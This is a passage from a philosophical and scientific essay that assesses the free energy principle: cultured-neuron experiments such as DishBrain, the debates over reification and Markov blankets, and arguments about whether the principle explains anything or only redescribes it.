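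Earlier work had already found such specialisation. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* attributed it to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, then asked whether the responses matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The 2023 study went further by predicting how the cultures would learn. It did so in five steps:

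1. Average the responses of the neurons that prefer each source over the first ten sessions.
2. Fit a simple network with two model neurons, each of which receives all 32 inputs.
3. Find the cost function whose slope gives the network's activity equation.
4. Match this function term by term with F for a generative model of two hidden sources. Activity then corresponds to the probability that a source is on, connection strengths to beliefs about which electrodes each source drives, and firing thresholds to the prior probability of each source.
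5. Derive a rule for changing the connections from the same function, and run the network forward to session 100.

The predicted connection strengths differed from the estimated ones by less than 4%, and Isomura and colleagues report that they could predict more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers estimated the connections by fitting the same kind of network to the recordings rather than measuring them directly. The second figure is a better test because it compares predictions with recorded activity. It would be easier to judge alongside the accuracy of a simpler forecast, such as assuming that the responses stay as they were in session 10.

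Isomura and colleagues also changed the neurons' excitability with drugs. Bicuculline, which raises it, and diazepam, which lowers it, both reduced the specialisation. In the simulated network, raising the prior probability of a source from 0.5 to 0.8 or lowering it to 0.2 had a similar effect. The researchers conclude that the neurons' excitability encodes the prior.

Another explanation is that learning works best at normal levels of activity, which both drugs disturb. A sharper test would also vary how often the sources are on. If bicuculline raises the prior to about 0.8, cultures given it should learn better when the sources are on 80% of the time. There is no particular reason to expect this recovery if the drug simply disrupts learning.

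Isomura and colleagues accept that a match between neural and Bayesian quantities is not enough, because the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data. Their predictions also require a single function to govern both the neurons' activity and the changes in their connections. That could have turned out to be false, so the study is a real test of a process theory. But the network's cost function and F are the same function, so a physiologist who described the network as Hebbian plasticity with a mechanism that keeps activity stable, and never mentioned probabilities, would predict the same numbers.

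*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls this study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. That seems fair when the study is compared with earlier work on cultures. But the neurons could not affect the pulses they received, so the study concerns perception and learning and does not show that anything regulates its observations by lowering F.

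### Cultured neurons that control a paddle

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that let cultures of human or mouse cortical neurons act in a simulation of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where and how often they stimulated the culture. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

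When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered a regular burst at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid the unpredictable stimulation by hitting the ball.

They compared performance in the first 5 minutes of a session with performance in the next 15. The 399 sessions were divided as follows:

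| Group | Sessions | Longer rallies after 5 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Dish with no cells | 80 | No |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| Paddle driven by simulated noise | 38 | No |

The human sessions came from only 11 cultures and the mouse sessions from 9. The reported p-value for the improvement in the human cultures, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, is what a paired t-test gives if all 138 sessions are treated as independent. Repeated sessions with the same culture are unlikely to be independent, so the p-value is probably too low. The human cultures also started out worse than the dishes with no cells, which left them more room to improve, but they outperformed every control group later in the session. Kagan and colleagues did not find robust learning from one day to the next.

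A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the original stimulation, others received silence after a miss before the ball restarted, and for others the ball bounced and play continued. Only the original stimulation led to significantly longer rallies over time. Later in the session, the cultures that received silence still did better than those without feedback.

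Feedback therefore seems to matter, but it is less clear that its unpredictability does. The stimulation after a hit and after a miss also differed in frequency and duration, which can themselves affect neurons. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular bursts might stabilise connections while the irregular stimulation disrupts them. If so, connections that produce hits would tend to survive, and others would keep changing until they produced hits too. In the 1940s, the cybernetician Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that worked on a similar principle and changed its settings at random whenever a variable left its permitted range. Such a system can learn to avoid disturbances without a generative model. A better test of active inference would match the two kinds of stimulation in strength, frequency and duration, and vary only their predictability.

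The prediction also depends on the generative model of the neurons in the dish, which nobody had specified. A predictable observation need not have a low surprisal, as with the unheated cellar, and random stimulation has a higher surprisal than a regular burst only under some models.

Kagan and colleagues had no generative model or q, so they couldn't calculate F and used the entropy of the neurons' firing as a stand-in for average surprisal. As they had predicted, this entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation. But it rose even more after silence, which produced less learning. They point out that the entropy of a culture's activity need not follow the entropy of its input. They call their results supportive but "not conclusive", and propose work with an explicit generative model as a next step.

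The public dispute was mainly about the words "intelligent" and "sentient". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) defended scientists' widespread negative reaction and questioned whether a layer of neurons had shown such behaviour. One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) liked the work but described the results as simple circuit responses.

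Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a technical, deflationary sense. The original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They conceded that they had left out some relevant earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. The PID controller that tunes its own gains would arguably be sentient by their definition too. The definition makes the claim easier to accept, but it also means a system can be sentient in this sense without any internal model.

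DishBrain tests a loose prediction inspired by active inference, and it doesn't meet any of the three conditions for a literal reading. A later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which artificial neural networks learn from rewards. The comparison can show which system learns from less experience, but a system that learns faster doesn't necessarily minimise free energy.

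### Active inference against rival theories

Having supporters of rival theories commit to different predictions before an experiment helps prevent them from adjusting their explanations to fit the results. One such project compares active inference with two other theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts form a whole that has causal power over itself. Neurorepresentationalism, like active inference, is a predictive processing theory, so it assumes that brains build models of the causes of their sensations.

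Corcoran (2025) reviews what each of the three theories is meant to explain and what kind of explanation it offers. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), the team will combine behavioural tests, brain imaging and electrical recordings with optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light. One question is whether neurons that are not firing can contribute to consciousness. The foundation describes the three theories' predictions as incompatible. The project apparently had no experimental results to report by late 2026.

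Optogenetics makes the project especially relevant to the literal reading, because researchers can use it to change a supposed prediction or error signal and observe the effect. But the project tests the theories as explanations of consciousness, so brains might still control movement by reducing prediction errors even if active inference did worse than its rivals. If active inference did better than integrated information theory but not neurorepresentationalism, the result might support predictive models in the brain without supporting the claim that action and perception minimise the same quantity.

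Measurements alone may not separate the theories. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, cites experiments on cultured neurons in which a measure from integrated information theory closely tracked Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much new data change a system's beliefs. The rank correlation was 0.879, where 1 would mean both measures put every case in the same order. Kearney sees this as a sign of a deeper mathematical connection. With a correlation this high, a recording that fits one theory may fit the other almost as well, so researchers need an intervention for which the two theories predict different outcomes.

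## Mistaking the model for the system

Many claims about free energy come from a mathematical model rather than from interventions, and critics say that researchers have sometimes taken features of the model for features of the organism. Doing this without grounds is called reification. Someone who opens a heating controller, finds a stored estimate and shows that changing it changes the heating has grounds for saying that the controller stores an estimate, but writing down an equation is not enough to support that claim.

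### From an equation to a purpose

One sentence can contain every step of the mistake: "We can write the heating circuit's dynamics as descending F, so the circuit minimises F, and it does this in order to survive."

"We can write the dynamics as descending F" is a claim about a description. It is true given a suitable generative model and q, and anyone can check it by hand. "The circuit minimises F" may be a shorter way of saying the same thing, but it can also be read literally, and then it requires the circuit to have parts that carry q or the slopes of F. Adding "in order to survive" attributes a purpose to the circuit. To support that, we would need to know why the circuit exists or keeps running, for instance that its owner would replace it if the room got cold, and the equation for the heater's power doesn't contain that information.

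A system can fit this description without acting to preserve itself, as a marble in a gently shaken bowl of oil does. The marble spends most of its time near the bottom, so positions further up the side have a higher surprisal. Apart from the shaking, the marble moves down the slope of surprisal, which is also the slope of F if q is exact.

Organisms are different, because they die if they stop regulating themselves. Van Es's doctoral thesis, *Tools for Thought* (2021), considers how much of this difference the free energy formalism captures. One chapter, written with Michael Kirchhoff, tries to translate ideas from enactivism into the formalism. Enactivism explains what organisms do more by their bodies, surroundings and history than by brain activity. The formalism can express how a living system marks itself off from its surroundings, but it does not capture precariousness, which means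 that the system's processes would run down without one another. If that is right, biology has to justify the words "in order to survive."

### Structure and construal

In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) traces much of the confusion to how models move between sciences. Andrews adopts an account in which a scientific model has a structure, such as a set of equations, and a construal, which is a scientist's interpretation of what the structure stands for.

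In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations for fish in the Adriatic:

prey: dN/dt = N(a − bP)

predators: dP/dt = P(cN − d)

N and P are the numbers of prey and predators, a is the growth rate of the prey, d is the death rate of the predators, and b and c describe what happens when the two meet. Over a full cycle, the number of prey averages d/c and the number of predators averages a/b. Fishing lowers a and raises d, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. This fitted the data of the biologist Umberto d'Ancona, who had found that predators flourished when the First World War nearly stopped fishing.

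The structure is the same in both cases, but N is a number of fish in one and a chemical concentration in the other. Problems start when someone reuses a structure and unknowingly keeps part of the old construal. Andrews thinks this has happened with free energy. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp turned Feynman's physical energy into a purely statistical measure but kept the name. According to Andrews, people who read F as a physical property of an organism are relying on an interpretation left over from physics.

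Andrews proposes using the name "free energy principle" only for the structure and calling a structure with a construal an "FEP model". This distinction would explain how the same principle can appear to support both materialism and dualism, and both the view that the mind is in the brain and the view that it extends beyond the brain. The equations support none of these positions, which come from the construal added in each paper. On this account, it is a category mistake to ask whether the principle is true or to demand that it make predictions, and researchers have to test each FEP model against the evidence separately.

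Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2025) object in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle* that people use the principle as a general model of self-organisation, not just as a bare structure. Such a model is still about self-organisation, just as a general model of sexual reproduction is still about reproduction even though it doesn't describe wombats in particular.

Andrews usefully separates the mathematics from claims such as "bacteria meet the principle's conditions", but anyone who makes such a claim can still be wrong.

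### Whose model is it?

In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es (2020) asks whether organisms use the models in the free energy literature or only scientists do. He defends instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools for predicting and organising observations. Scientific realism holds that science can reasonably aim for true or approximately true descriptions of the world, including parts that nobody can observe.

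According to van Es, the literature uses "model" in both senses and switches between them without justifying it. Suppose a zoologist records where a fish spends its time and builds a generative model that gives a low probability to the fish being out of water. The zoologist can use the model to predict where the fish will be tomorrow, but it doesn't follow that the fish uses it too. Van Es accepts that the states of organisms really vary with the states of their surroundings, and is an instrumentalist only about the models that describe this variation.

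Another argument is that nothing an organism has can count as a model. As Andrews reconstructs it, an organism's states merely covary with its surroundings, whereas scientific models represent their targets. Van Es considers only one alternative account, in which scientific models depend on the social practices of scientists, and organisms have no such practices.

Andrews replies that many philosophers deny that scientific models must represent anything. More importantly, a generative model is just a joint probability distribution, and there is no reason it should have to meet the standards for a scientist's model. The heating program in *One Agent per Zone* stores and uses such a distribution, although it belongs to no scientific community. Van Es is right that fitting a generative model to a fish does not put one inside the fish. But some regulators do contain one, so we have to check each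 case.

### Statistical blankets and physical boundaries

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) find a similar confusion in writing about boundaries. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. Bruineberg and colleagues explain them with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. Movement in a house may come from a burglar or a neighbour's cat. Movement sets off the alarm, but so can a power surge. If a neighbour called Gloria hears the alarm, she phones the owner.

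The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once the owner knows about these four, a call from Gloria provides no further evidence about whether anything moved. The power surge belongs to the blanket because it is another possible explanation for the alarm. These four things do not surround the movement as skin surrounds a body.

Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket a "Pearl blanket". It shows which variables matter for an inference. A "Friston blanket", made up of sensory and active states, is supposed to be the real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Researchers have used Friston blankets to argue about where the mind ends, what counts as a living system and how societies hold together. Bruineberg and colleagues say that the mathematics of Pearl blankets cannot justify these conclusions without further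 philosophical premises.

The heating controller shows why. Suppose the heater is disconnected, the room affects a sensor, the sensor sets the voltage in a wire, and the wire sets the state of a circuit, with a little noise at each step. The circuit's blanket is the wire, because once we know the voltage, neither the sensor nor the room gives any more information about the circuit. But the room's blanket is the sensor, for the same reason in reverse. These blankets don't settle whether the controller begins at the wire or at the sensor. We could also say that it begins at its plastic case, which isn't one of the variables.

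Bruineberg and colleagues recommend separating two research programmes. In "inference with a model", someone uses a model to work something out, as when a neuroscientist estimates brain activity from a scan. In "inference within a model", someone models a system together with its surroundings and treats one part as inferring the state of the other. Only the second programme could be used to establish where an organism ends, and only with extra premises. *There is no "inference within a model"*, a commentary on their article, argues, however, that an instrumentalist version of the second programme has no future and that neither kind of Markov blanket is the right tool for settling where the mind ends.

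Kirchhoff and colleagues think Bruineberg and colleagues have overlooked another option, that a blanket can represent a real boundary indirectly and approximately without being the boundary. Someone has to interpret the blanket, as with a scale model of a bridge, but that doesn't make the interpretation arbitrary. This is a reasonable defence of using blankets to describe boundaries that we have other reasons to accept. In the heating example, an electrician might count the sensor as part of the controller because the two are sold together and fail together, which are good reasons but don't come from the blanket.

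Seth and colleagues, who also commented on the article, prefer a continuum from blankets as instruments to blankets as real boundaries. The claim that a cell's membrane is a blanket grows stronger as biologists learn what can cross the membrane and where. Gomez-Marin (2022), in *Making life and mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, warns that metaphors turned into mathematical models "can become mindless metaphysics".

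### A map of things that look like maps

Critics often describe reification as confusing the map (the scientist's model) with the territory (the system). Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that this accusation is itself a fallacy. Some parts of the world keep track of other parts, and so look as if they had maps. The free energy principle gives scientists a map of these parts. A scientist can use it to model something that appears to model its surroundings without confusing the two.

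A researcher can say that a system contains a model of its environment without mistaking the researcher's own model for the system, just as a photographer can say that a tourist in a photograph is reading a map without mistaking the photograph for the street. But the tourist might be holding a folded newspaper that looks like a map, and someone would have to look at the paper to find out. Checking whether the system contains a model likewise requires examining the system.

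The same three authors developed their reply in the 2025 paper that supplied the derivation discussed earlier. The two versions differ in emphasis and sometimes in substance:

| | 2022 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system literally infer? | It need not; this is an "as if" description | It need not; inference is a "useful explanatory fiction" |
| What is the generative model? | The scientist's model, but also the "territory" | The scientist's model, which the internal states do not encode |
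| How good are the resulting models? | Optimal, given what the modeller knows | Easier to work with and more economical |
| Can users of the principle reify it? | Yes, by taking their own model for the true one | Yes, "in principle" |

The 2022 paper's claim of optimality rests on a link with maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. If we know only that a sensor's readings have a mean of 20 °C and a variance of 2, the rule gives the normal distribution N(20, 2). But suppose the heater is always fully on or fully off, so the readings jump between about 18.6 °C and 21.4 °C. The model's mean and variance are still correct, but the reading it treats as most probable, 20 °C, never occurs.

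Ramstead and colleagues accept that optimal reasoning from poor information can give a poor model. But then "optimal" describes how a modeller should reason from what is known, which doesn't show whether the system reasons that way. Their argument that it does starts by assuming that systems model their surroundings and do so optimally.

The 2022 paper also redefines the terms of the dispute. It suggests treating the generative model as the territory and q as the map, so that confusing map and territory means confusing these two distributions. But both distributions belong to the scientist's description. The critics asked whether that description as a whole matches the organism, and their question can't be stated in the new terms.

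The 2025 paper is clearer that the generative model belongs to the scientist, while the internal states look as if they encode q. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that much of the literature contradicts this. They trace the disagreement to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network whose connections do hold a generative model. They add that claiming that the brain encodes one would arguably confuse the map with the territory. That seems to concede van Es's main complaint, but it goes too far. A neuroscientist may propose that connections in the cortex hold a generative model, as in predictive coding. This may be false, but it isn't a confusion if the neuroscientist offers evidence about the connections.

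It is unclear whether "useful explanatory fiction" is a retreat from the claims of 2022. Ramstead and colleagues posted a second version of the 2022 paper in June 2025, four months after the date on the other paper, and it still contains the claim of optimality. Both papers also defend mainly the mathematics. They admit that the language around it has at times been ambiguous, and critics objected largely to this language and the conclusions people drew from it.

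### The literalist fallacy

Kirchhoff and colleagues deny that instrumentalism follows if inference is a fiction. They say that instrumentalists commit a "literalist fallacy" when they argue that instrumentalism about the theory must be true because the models do not literally match real systems. That argument works only if realists have to believe that good models are literally true, and most realists do not believe this.

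One of their examples is the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that runs in perfectly reversible steps. No real engine does this, but the model gives the highest efficiency any real engine can reach. An engine that takes in heat at 600 K and gives it off at 300 K can turn at most half of the heat into work, and engineers can measure how far a real engine falls below that limit. So a model can contain truths about real things even when the thing it describes doesn't exist.

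Kirchhoff and colleagues think that models based on the free energy principle involve mixed claims of this sort, about neurons and reflex arcs, which are supposed to be real, and about F, which is an abstract device. They also treat ergodicity as an abstract device. In an ergodic system, the share of time spent in a state over a long period equals the probability of finding the system in that state at a random moment. Colombo and Palacios objected that organisms aren't ergodic, partly because evolution keeps changing which states are possible. Kirchhoff and colleagues answer that ergodicity is a modelling choice, and a fair approximation for something like human body temperature, which stays around 36.5 °C. This is convincing for an adult's temperature over a month, but less so for a caterpillar about to become a butterfly.

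They also quote a proposal by the philosopher Jakob Hohwy for a literal claim that is weaker than saying a system computes with probabilities. On this proposal, a system literally performs approximate inference if its states come close to those it would have if it computed the exact posterior. This definition is clear but easy to meet. If we relabel an ordinary thermometer so that the 16 °C mark reads 18 °C and the 24 °C mark reads 22 °C, it shows the posterior mean for every reading under the heating model. Few people would say that changing the labels made the thermometer perform inference.

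The charge of a literalist fallacy succeeds against a bad argument for instrumentalism, but it is meant to show only that realism is still "a live and tenable option". To go further, a realist has to say which parts of a model are approximately true and how closely they match the system. We can compare a real engine's efficiency with that of the Carnot engine. But a plain heating circuit stores no q to compare with the posterior, so it is hard to see what the model's q approximates.

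In a short summary of their article, Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff say that the success of active inference models of eye movements is initial evidence for realism. In one such study, which the article describes, Parr and colleagues (2019) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people searched a simple scene. They found that the coupling between two attention networks changed during the search, and called this consistent with the idea that the connections encode beliefs about what a person would see by looking somewhere. The change in coupling is a real finding about the brain, if the method for estimating it is sound. But we would also expect some change under other theories of short-term memory, so the study provides only weak support for this interpretation.

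Kirchhoff and colleagues agree with Van Es that generative models capture real statistical relations between organisms and their surroundings. They disagree about whether this makes the model similar enough to its target to count as a partly true description, but the answer would not change what a zoologist expects the fish to do.

### A spherical moon and a frictionless track

Kirchhoff returned to these questions in a book, *The Idealized Mind* (2025), which the Brains Blog discussed in a series of posts. In *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff’s: The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff says that models of the mind use idealised terms with no counterpart in reality, and that brains do not literally compute, nor do neurons literally send messages. Kirchhoff still regards such models as compatible with a version of scientific realism.

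This position is harder to classify than the earlier one. In another post, the philosopher Zoe Drayson reads the book as saying that some scientific theories are neither true nor false. The article on the literalist fallacy had left realists free to hold that models can be true or false.

*The Physics of 'As If'* is Friston's response to the book's chapter on the free energy principle. For Friston, "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence, because the equations for how a brain's states change are also equations for inference under a generative model. Friston says that, at a suitable scale, inference can be an exact description of the dynamics of populations of neurons rather than an approximation. Similarly, an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and that description is exact at the astronomer's scale, although someone who wants to land there needs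 a finer one that includes craters.

Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, agrees with this claim about a suitable scale, but adds that the moon's motion is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. Kirchhoff compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights. Under this law, a ball that rolls down one side of a U-shaped track rises to the same height on the other side, whatever the shape of the track. Real balls lose height to friction and air resistance. The law holds in an idealised model, and Kirchhoff doesn't count this against Galileo or Friston.

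So Friston and Kirchhoff do not disagree about the mathematics, at least in this exchange, but they use "exact" differently. Friston means that two descriptions are equivalent and that nothing relevant is missing at the chosen scale, whereas Kirchhoff means that a description fits a real object without any idealisation. By Kirchhoff's stricter standard, the moon is not a sphere even for astronomers, because those who measure its distance to within centimetres with lasers have to allow for its slightly uneven shape. "Exact at a suitable scale" therefore often means that the errors are too small to matter for some purpose.

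A coarse description of a system can be exact. Suppose a heater has two sensors, and each raises or lowers the heater's power in proportion to how far its reading is below or above 20 °C. The change in power then depends only on the average of the two readings, so we can ignore the individual values. Now suppose each sensor has an effect only when its reading is below 20 °C. Readings of 16 °C and 24 °C raise the power, but two readings of 20 °C do not, even though both pairs have the same average. The average no longer determines the change in power, and renaming the average would not fix this.

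Whether brains are more like the first heater or the second is an empirical question. Friston asserts in his post that a suitable scale exists, and Kirchhoff accepts this, but neither presents measurements showing that real populations of neurons meet the conditions. They also seem to differ over what the equivalence permits. Friston says it licenses a teleological interpretation of the brain, meaning one in terms of purposes. This is the last step of the slide. We can also rewrite the dynamics of the marble in the bowl as descent on F, so the equivalence may permit talk of purposes but cannot be evidence for them.

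Friston makes a related argument in a footnote. Modellers who apply three standard simplifications to the equations arrive at predictive coding. Friston suggests that the brain may make these simplifications too, because a system that keeps F low also keeps complexity low, and so may look as if it simplifies. That is possible, but modellers usually treat groups of hidden states as independent to make the calculation manageable, which gives us no reason to expect the same shortcut in neurons.

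Wolfgang Stegemann, a reader who commented on Kirchhoff's introduction, rejects the comparison with physics. Stegemann argues that friction is measurable, so it is clear what setting it to zero means. Nobody has said what a neural "representation" is in the ordinary case, so it is unclear what the idealised version leaves out. This is a good objection to loose talk of representation, but it doesn't apply to a controller that stores an estimate. An engineer can measure the gap between that estimate and the posterior mean, so "it computes the posterior mean" is an idealisation in the ordinary sense.

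With Galileo's law, we can also see the real case approach the ideal one, because the ball rises closer to its starting height when we polish the track. The free energy principle has yet to match this. A comparable test would measure the gap between a system's most likely states and the path that descent on F implies, and check whether it closes as conditions improve. Simulations by Aguilera and colleagues came close to such a test for linear systems, and the gap did not close.

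## Explanation or redescription

Williams (2021) argues in *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?* that even if someone repaired all the mathematics, so that an observer could describe any persisting system as minimising F, we would still not know why these systems persist. On this view, the principle seems to explain brains only because people conflate two claims.

On what Williams calls the descriptive reading, an observer can redescribe the fact that a system persists as if the system were minimising F. On the explanatory reading, the system persists because its mechanisms carry out this minimisation, with probability models and variational inference. Williams's argument has four premises:

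1. The argument from persistence supports the descriptive reading at most.
2. The descriptive reading leaves open which mechanisms keep a system going.
3. The explanatory reading would tell us something about brains if it were true.
4. The explanatory reading is not a condition of existence, because some systems persist without such mechanisms.

So neither reading both holds for everything that persists and gives us a reason to think that brains minimise F. Williams criticises what Friston has called the "high road" to predictive processing, which starts from what anything must be like to exist and ends with a theory of the brain. Williams does not object to the "low road" of gathering evidence about brains.

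### Do the premises hold?

The third premise needs little defence, since a brain is one of the things that persist. The others are more open to dispute.

In support of the fourth, Williams points to thermostats and the steam-engine governor. Engineers understand these devices well enough to build them, and no part of either performs variational inference. A defender could object that neither device maintains itself. A governor regulates an engine, but it lasts because its iron is durable, so the explanatory reading may hold only for living things. But the argument from persistence relies only on a boundary and a set of characteristic states, which gives no reason to treat living things differently. Someone would have to show from biology that organisms in particular cannot survive without variational inference.

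A defender could also lower the standard for what counts as carrying out inference until even a relabelled thermometer meets it. The explanatory reading would then be true of more systems, but we would learn less about a system from knowing that the reading is true of it.

Bayes' theorem supports the second premise. Let M be the hypothesis that a brain has mechanisms that minimise F, and let D be the fact that an observer can describe the brain as minimising F. If D holds for every persisting system, whatever its mechanisms, then:

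p(D | M) = p(D | not M) = 1, so p(M | D) = p(M)

Someone who gave M a probability of 20% before learning D should still give it 20% afterwards. D could be evidence about mechanisms only if some persisting systems lacked it, and then D would no longer be a condition of existence. It might even be evidence against M. The circuit that kept a running average of its readings estimated the room's temperature well, but it failed the steady-state version of the principle because of its memory.

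The first premise faces an objection from the history of the free-energy principle. The usual argument is that an organism cannot evaluate surprisal, so it has to minimise F instead, which sounds like an account of how organisms survive. Williams quotes Friston and co-authors, who call minimum surprise a truism and write that "the free-energy principle explains how that truism is realised". Williams replies that the need to minimise surprisal comes from how we choose to describe the organism, and that the organism itself may never face this problem. The plain heating circuit never faces it, because it keeps surprisal low by subtracting its reading from 20, without calculating surprisal or F.

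Williams allows that the argument might provide a "how-possibly" model, an account of one way a system could keep surprisal low. For the model to explain how a system actually does so, researchers have to show that its parts correspond to parts of the system.

Williams also grants, for the sake of argument, that every persisting system has a Markov blanket and a steady state. Work by Biehl and colleagues and by Aguilera and colleagues suggests this is too generous. If so, even the descriptive reading covers only some persisting systems.

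### Explaining without a mechanism

Perhaps the two readings leave out a third possibility, that the principle explains persistence without describing any mechanism. A reviewer of Williams's paper raised this objection, using Fisher's principle as an example. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. If a population has 100 females and 50 males, the average male has twice as many children as the average female, because every child has one mother and one father. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and males will become more common until the advantage disappears. This explains the ratio in many species without describing how any of them determines sex.

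Williams replies that an explanation of this kind would still give no reason to look for free energy minimisation in the brain. Williams also argues that Fisher's explanation depends on facts that could have been otherwise, above all that natural selection favours parents with more descendants. The argument for the free energy principle is meant to apply to every possible bounded system, so it cannot rely on such facts.

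An explanation similar to Fisher's works for the heating controller. Under integral control, the power stops changing only when the reading is 20 °C, so if the system settles, it must settle at 20 °C, whatever the size of the room, the weather or the make of the heater. This explains why an open window has no lasting effect, and it rules out a final reading of 12 °C. The steady-state density describes a broken heater just as well as a working one, so it doesn't rule out any temperature.

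### The comparison with evolution

Jakob Hohwy has defended the principle as a unifying theory against critics who call it preposterous that one principle should explain everything about the mind. His main argument, reported in *From Explanatory Ambition to Explanatory Power* (Harkness, 2015), a commentary on one of his articles, is that the theory of evolution is just as ambitious and nobody rejects it for that reason. He considers both theories so fundamental that they must hold everywhere or not at all, and holds that only evidence can decide which.

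Hohwy is right that a theory's ambition is no objection to it. But natural selection requires individuals to differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and some populations do not meet this condition. If all the plants in a field are genetically identical, selection cannot make the next generation taller. Biologists can therefore check whether selection could have produced a trait, and they sometimes find that chance produced it instead. The free energy principle in its widest form offers no similar contrast between cases where it applies and cases where it does not, because it is supposed to cover every persisting thing.

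Harkness accepts that the principle unifies phenomena, but distinguishes this from explaining them. Two phenomena can obey the same equation without having a common cause, as the chemical reactions and the Adriatic fish did. Harkness thinks the principle unifies more strongly than Bayesian theory alone, because its users try to link its terms to the anatomy and chemistry of the brain. This counts in favour of their process theories, and would still do so if the claim about every persisting thing were false. Gomez-Marin warns that "seeking to understand everything in principle, we may explain nothing in practice".

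### A guide to mechanisms

Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism behind it, including its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Harkness borrows an example from the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan. A driver can use the temperature gauge on a car's dashboard to predict that the engine is about to overheat, but the gauge does not explain why. A model explains the overheating only if its variables correspond to parts of the engine and the relations between the variables correspond to what those parts do to one another.

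This standard clashes with how proponents of the principle often argue. They derive claims about the brain from definitions and general mathematics, whereas a mechanist wants to explain the brain by studying its parts. The derivations also leave out most of the biological detail that a mechanist would count as the explanation. Harkness concludes that the principle has little explanatory power as it stands, because it describes how a brain ought to work without specifying how it actually does.

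Harkness nevertheless thinks the principle can guide the search for mechanisms. On this view, a description of what a part does is a sketch of a mechanism, with gaps for later research to fill. For example, the role of precision in the theory is to give reliable signals more influence, but the theory does not specify what in the brain plays that role. Harkness cites a proposal that dopamine does so for sensory signals.

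Suppose someone sees two images in the same place, and the images compete until only one is visible. The theory suggests that precision settles the competition. A researcher could study how dopamine might change the strength of the competing signals, at a lower level, or how the weighting of signals contributes to attention, at a higher level. If both links held up, this sketch would become part of an explanation.

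This is a reasonable research strategy, but it can continue after any particular answer is abandoned. Friston and Parr now assign the precision of sensory signals to acetylcholine and link dopamine to choices between actions. Either assignment could be right, and the principle is compatible with both, so the experiments that decide between them will support a hypothesis about chemistry rather than the principle. A claim that names a chemical, such as "dopamine sets precision", explains something only if changing the dopamine changes the weighting in the predicted way.

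Hohwy gives the principle a similar role. As Williams reports, Hohwy accepts that evidence cannot count against the principle, but thinks the principle should regulate how we construct process theories. These theories conform to the principle but don't follow from it, because they need further assumptions about particular systems. Williams asks what the principle adds to those assumptions. If every persisting system conforms to it anyway, the principle gives us no reason to prefer process theories that mention F.

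One could defend the guide by its results instead of its derivation, since many useful hunches in science have had poor justifications. Baltieri and Buckley's self-tuning PID controller is a modest success of this kind, because treating gains as precisions suggested a way to adjust them. But a fair judgment would have to compare the guide with others, since Rao and Ballard had their model of the visual cortex in 1999, before the principle existed.

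### Free energy as a constraint

Another defence treats F as a constraint on mechanisms. The walls of an engine's cylinder, for example, constrain the hot gas so it pushes the piston instead of spreading in all directions. Some mechanists think biological explanations should include such constraints along with parts and activities, because without them no useful work would get done. One might then argue that a brain must keep its prediction errors low over the long run, and that this limits how its parts can be organised.

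However, the mechanists mean physical energy that can do work, and variational free energy is not energy of that kind. A constraint must also rule something out, but on the descriptive reading F rules out no mechanism that keeps a system in existence.

The idea works better for systems we already know contain a generative model. In the heating controller with a stored estimate, the parts are connected so that the estimate and the power can change only in the ways given by the slopes of F. The wiring is a real constraint, and F describes it compactly. But we learned this by examining the wiring, so the constraint cannot be our reason for believing that the controller has a model.

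### Least action

Friston and colleagues answer the charge that the free energy principle is empty by comparing it with Hamilton's principle of least action. Hamilton's principle is just as unfalsifiable on its own, yet nobody concludes that mechanics is empty.

To use the principle, a physicist writes down a Lagrangian, which for a ball of mass m at height h with speed v is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy:

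L = ½mv² − mgh

The action of a path is L added up over time. The ball takes a path for which small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. For this Lagrangian, that condition implies that the ball accelerates downwards at g.

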